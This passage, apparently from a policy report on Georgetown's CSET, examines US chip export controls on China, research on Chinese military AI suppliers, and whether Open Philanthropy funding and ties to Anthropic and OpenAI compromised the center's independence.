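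The two sides also disagreed about how bad it would be if China won. MichaelDickens argued that pushing for a race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, turns out to be hard. Some effective altruists in AI policy disagreed, according to Habryka, who did not share their view. They thought that an AI faithful to the Chinese government's values would be about as bad as one out of control, so a 5% risk of losing control could be worth taking to prevent a greater risk of a Chinese victory. MichaelDickens found this unreasonable because China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good lives.

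The thread contains more recollections and rumors than documents, and Habryka warned readers to treat some of the rumors with great caution. But it explains why people who all fear an AI catastrophe can disagree about whether the controls helped, which is a clear case of Muehlhauser's "sign uncertainty".

### The controls since 2022

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon got around the first version of the controls by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data just slowly enough to stay legal but were still very capable. The government banned their export to China in 2023, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". In December 2024 the administration announced more controls on chipmaking equipment and software.

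In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued a much wider rule, which Nvidia attacked (Fortune, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls*, 2025). The rule put limits on chip exports to about 120 countries besides China, according to The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Washington Examiner's statement that Trump's officials rescinded "the rule" almost certainly refers to this later measure, because the October 2022 controls on China survived.

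Trump loosened the export controls in August 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The newest chips still required a license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told exporters that the requirement applied to any company headquartered in China, even if it bought through an affiliate abroad, according to Hoodline's *Feds Move To Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026). The guidance covered Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350x.

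The results so far give some support to the critics. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, as The Wire China reported. In 2020, Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of a fully domestic equipment industry "bleak", but CSET later found, using data for 2025, that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share. Those gains weaken Matheny's 2019 argument that equipment controls had not led China to make substitutes, but they don't refute Khan and Flynn's forecast, since a company can sell more equipment without matching the most advanced Dutch machines.

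*The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, a July 2024 article in Foreign Affairs by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET and the Georgetown professor Charles Kupchan, argued that there were limits to what the controls could achieve. CSET does not take an institutional position on every question its staff study, so neither this article nor Khan's papers can be taken as the view of the whole center.

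### Who supplies the Chinese military

In 2025 CSET published evidence on whether a government can tell China's military suppliers from its ordinary companies, a question central to the 2022 rule. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines nearly 3,000 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identifies the winners and who owned them. State-owned defense groups were still leading suppliers, but many contracts went to younger, smaller companies that reported no state ownership.

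Public notices leave out secret purchases, and a contract award does not prove that the product worked. Still, the finding raises a problem for CSET's earlier advice, in which Khan and Flynn wanted to keep selling chips to peaceful buyers but not to the military. A list of forbidden buyers will miss many small firms that few people outside China have heard of, so the study gives Biden's officials some support for their broader ban.

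The study adds to what outsiders know about the Chinese military, but its findings are not evidence that it changed any policy. To show that, CSET would need to identify a decision that officials made differently because of the study.

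## Whether a center funded mainly by one donor gave independent advice

Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money in its early years, and by 2023 people from the foundation and the center sat on the boards of two leading AI companies. Critics suspected that the foundation's beliefs about AI were shaping the advice officials received, and that this advice helped companies in which the foundation's main donor had a stake. The evidence supports the suspicion about beliefs much better than the one about profit. No critic has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy told CSET what to conclude.

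### Politico's account of a network

Brendan Bordelon set out the case in October 2023 in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article is mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work temporarily as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Bordelon placed CSET in the same network because Open Philanthropy funded it almost entirely and some Horizon fellows worked there. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, and its senior director for programs had both previously worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

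The critics Bordelon quoted thought the network was drawing Washington's attention to the wrong dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called its fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature" of reality. AI systems were already spreading bias and misinformation and threatening privacy and copyright, and Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect these problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He argued that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so a debate about extinction could use up the one chance to deal with present harms.

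Raji also explained how large companies could benefit from a proposal by two senators to require a government license for work on advanced AI. Few companies could meet the requirements, so licensing might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden those rich companies and spare start-ups, which were building less dangerous systems. A license could cost the leading companies money and still make it harder for others to catch up.

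This part of the charge does not fit CSET well. Bordelon named Matheny, by then at RAND, and Paul Scharre of CNAS as supporters of licensing, but named nobody at CSET. Murdick had testified to Congress about AI's long-term risks, yet much of CSET's work was about China and chips. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, told Politico that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She also said that some of its researchers emphasized the harms AI was already causing.

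Venkatasubramanian also complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". That describes the fellowships better than it describes CSET, which named its main funder from the start. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, compared the network with ordinary corporate lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022. CSET received an average of about $15 million a year from Open Philanthropy. But officials know that a lobbyist speaks for a client, and they may more readily treat a university report as disinterested.

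### Ted Cruz's letters and Ben Buchanan's salary

Senator Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the subject in July 2024 in letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and they had finished the early ones on time with only 150 new AI staff. Cruz suspected that outsiders had done some of the work under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets university and nonprofit staff work temporarily in government while still employed by their institutions. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so people outside government cannot easily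 count them.

Cruz alleged that AI companies were using the Act to influence policy "from the inside". His letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), named Moskovitz and the former Google head Eric Schmidt, but not CSET. He relied on a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying officials' salaries. In September Cruz also sent Matheny questions about RAND's part in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

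Cruz and the critics Politico quoted wanted nearly opposite things and agreed only that established AI companies stood to gain. Cruz dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase, while Raji wanted lawmakers to act on bias and Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The best-documented use of the Act by someone from CSET is the appointment of Ben Buchanan, a member of the center's founding team. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) includes records showing that Matheny brought him into the White House to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his government work, although Cruz had described the program as a way for agencies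 to get talent "at no cost".

The records show that a former CSET director used the Act to hire a colleague from CSET, but not that Open Philanthropy or the center asked for the appointment or told Buchanan what to recommend. Payroll records also cannot show whether he felt any loyalty to a center he might return to. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that while in the White House he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

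The newspaper also stressed that Anthropic benefited from the chip export controls Buchanan had worked on, since the company urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. But Matheny had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in January 2019, about two years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's interest cannot explain where CSET's advice came from, though it could give people a reason to defend the policy later.

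Zwetsloot defended the fellowships by pointing to the government's shortage of experts. He told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped programs like Horizon would one day be unnecessary. Even critics of the network agreed that too few people in Washington understood the technology. The shortage is a good reason to borrow experts from universities, but it also makes their backgrounds more important, because an office without its own expert cannot easily check a borrowed one's advice.

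### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

The suspicion about profit is based on personal and financial ties. The dates below come from Politico, the Washington Examiner, Fortune (2024) and Fortune (2025).

| Date | Person | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy | member of OpenAI's board |
| 2021 | Dustin Moskovitz | investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round |
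| 2021 to November 2023 | Helen Toner of CSET | member of OpenAI's board |
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, by then at RAND | joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| by October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | one of Anthropic's four board members |
| 2025 | Dustin Moskovitz | transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity |

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board matters most for CSET, because he was the investigator for both its founding grant and the large renewal of August 2021. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, which addresses the charge of personal gain, but a director is still supposed to look after the company's interests. Politico did not report whether he had joined the board by the time of the renewal.

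Matheny's position on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's directors, is weaker evidence about CSET because he had left the center two and a half years earlier. A RAND spokesman said the organization had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

Levine called the idea that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from those shares if Anthropic succeeds, but his charity has more to spend. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, The New York Times expected the investment to be worth billions, according to an article quoted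 in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz had by then said publicly that he feared AI, including Anthropic's, was advancing too fast for society to control, which an investor who cared mainly about the share price would have had little reason to say.

The foundation may soon depend on Anthropic in another way. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that it is a favorite of the company's executives and will probably receive much of the money they give away. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Such dependence would have little bearing on CSET's earlier work, but it would matter if the foundation made the center another large grant.

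### Sam Altman's complaint

Toner's seat on OpenAI's board led to the only publicly known case of an AI company's chief executive objecting to a CSET paper. In October 2023 she and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can make their promises about AI credible. CSET summarized the paper's main idea as "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that will harm the sender if it breaks its word. For example, a government that publicly commits to testing its AI models will look bad if it doesn't.

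The paper also compared AI companies, and praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Toner to say that the paper "could cause problems", according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner answered that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her.

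Altman also tried to have Toner removed from the board, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). Several people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented some directors' views to others while doing so, which became one of the board's grievances when it dismissed him that November. OpenAI said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and Toner left the board.

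The episode shows that a CSET researcher was willing to publish criticism of OpenAI, a company she helped oversee and Open Philanthropy had once funded. It also shows that her two jobs could conflict, since she ended up apologizing for her research. But it is weak evidence of whether CSET would contradict its own funder. OpenAI did not fund the center, and the company described favorably was the one in which Moskovitz had invested and on whose board Muehlhauser sat. Toner and her co-authors may have been right about the two companies, but readers could judge that better if they knew about both sets of ties.

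### Instruction, selection and the choice of subjects

A donor can influence a think tank by telling it what to say, by funding people who already agree, or by deciding which subjects get money. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy gave CSET instructions, and its later general-support grants left the choice of projects to CSET. The foundation has also supported people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen reported that two groups the foundation funded reached opposing conclusions about whether language models make biological attacks easier, and that the foundation gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk.

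There is strong evidence, much of it from Open Philanthropy itself, that the foundation chose like-minded people. It funded Matheny partly because he shared its outlook, and Toner had been on its staff. CSET likewise accepts money from donors who "share our interest in security and emerging technology" and respect its independence. People chosen this way can sincerely agree with the foundation without being told what to say.

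Such agreement can still mislead officials. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding CSET, RAND, CNAS and the Horizon fellows. A senator's aide who heard similar advice from all four might have taken it for four independent opinions, although the same foundation had chosen to support them all.

Open Philanthropy also influenced which subjects got attention. It paid for a large center on AI and national security while groups concerned with civil rights had much less money, and Raji complained that her side was also less organized. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical researchers said the network of funded staff was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. The foundation tolerated disagreement, but that does not answer this complaint, because people can disagree freely about biological attacks while nobody funds a study of biased hiring software. At CSET,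 though, the subject that gained most was competition with China, not human extinction, so critics who feared an obsession with doomsday were wrong about this center.

### The newer donors

CSET's newer donors make it less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but some have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds advanced AI, gave at least $1 million in 2025. Apple and Nvidia gave much less. The government policies that CSET studies can directly affect these companies' profits. Schmidt is also among the donors, and both Cruz and Venkatasubramanian had criticized him for placing people in government in the same way as Open Philanthropy. CSET also invites companies to join its Forum, a membership program that offers closer contact with its experts.

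Nvidia's gift of under $15,000 is too small to worry about. In the same year, CSET published research on Chinese military suppliers that, by CSET's account, informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Those exports are part of Nvidia's business, so the gift plainly did not keep CSET from publishing on the subject. Google.org's money is a harder case because losing it could lead to job cuts. A company that gives year by year can also stop sooner than a foundation that has promised five years of funding, so any fear of offending it is more immediate.

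CSET's ties to government deserve the same scrutiny. In October 2025 it set up an advisory board whose founding members include Alan Estevez, who ran the export control bureau when it issued the 2022 chip rules. He knows the subject well, but CSET's analysts now have to judge the results of a policy that one of their advisers carried out.
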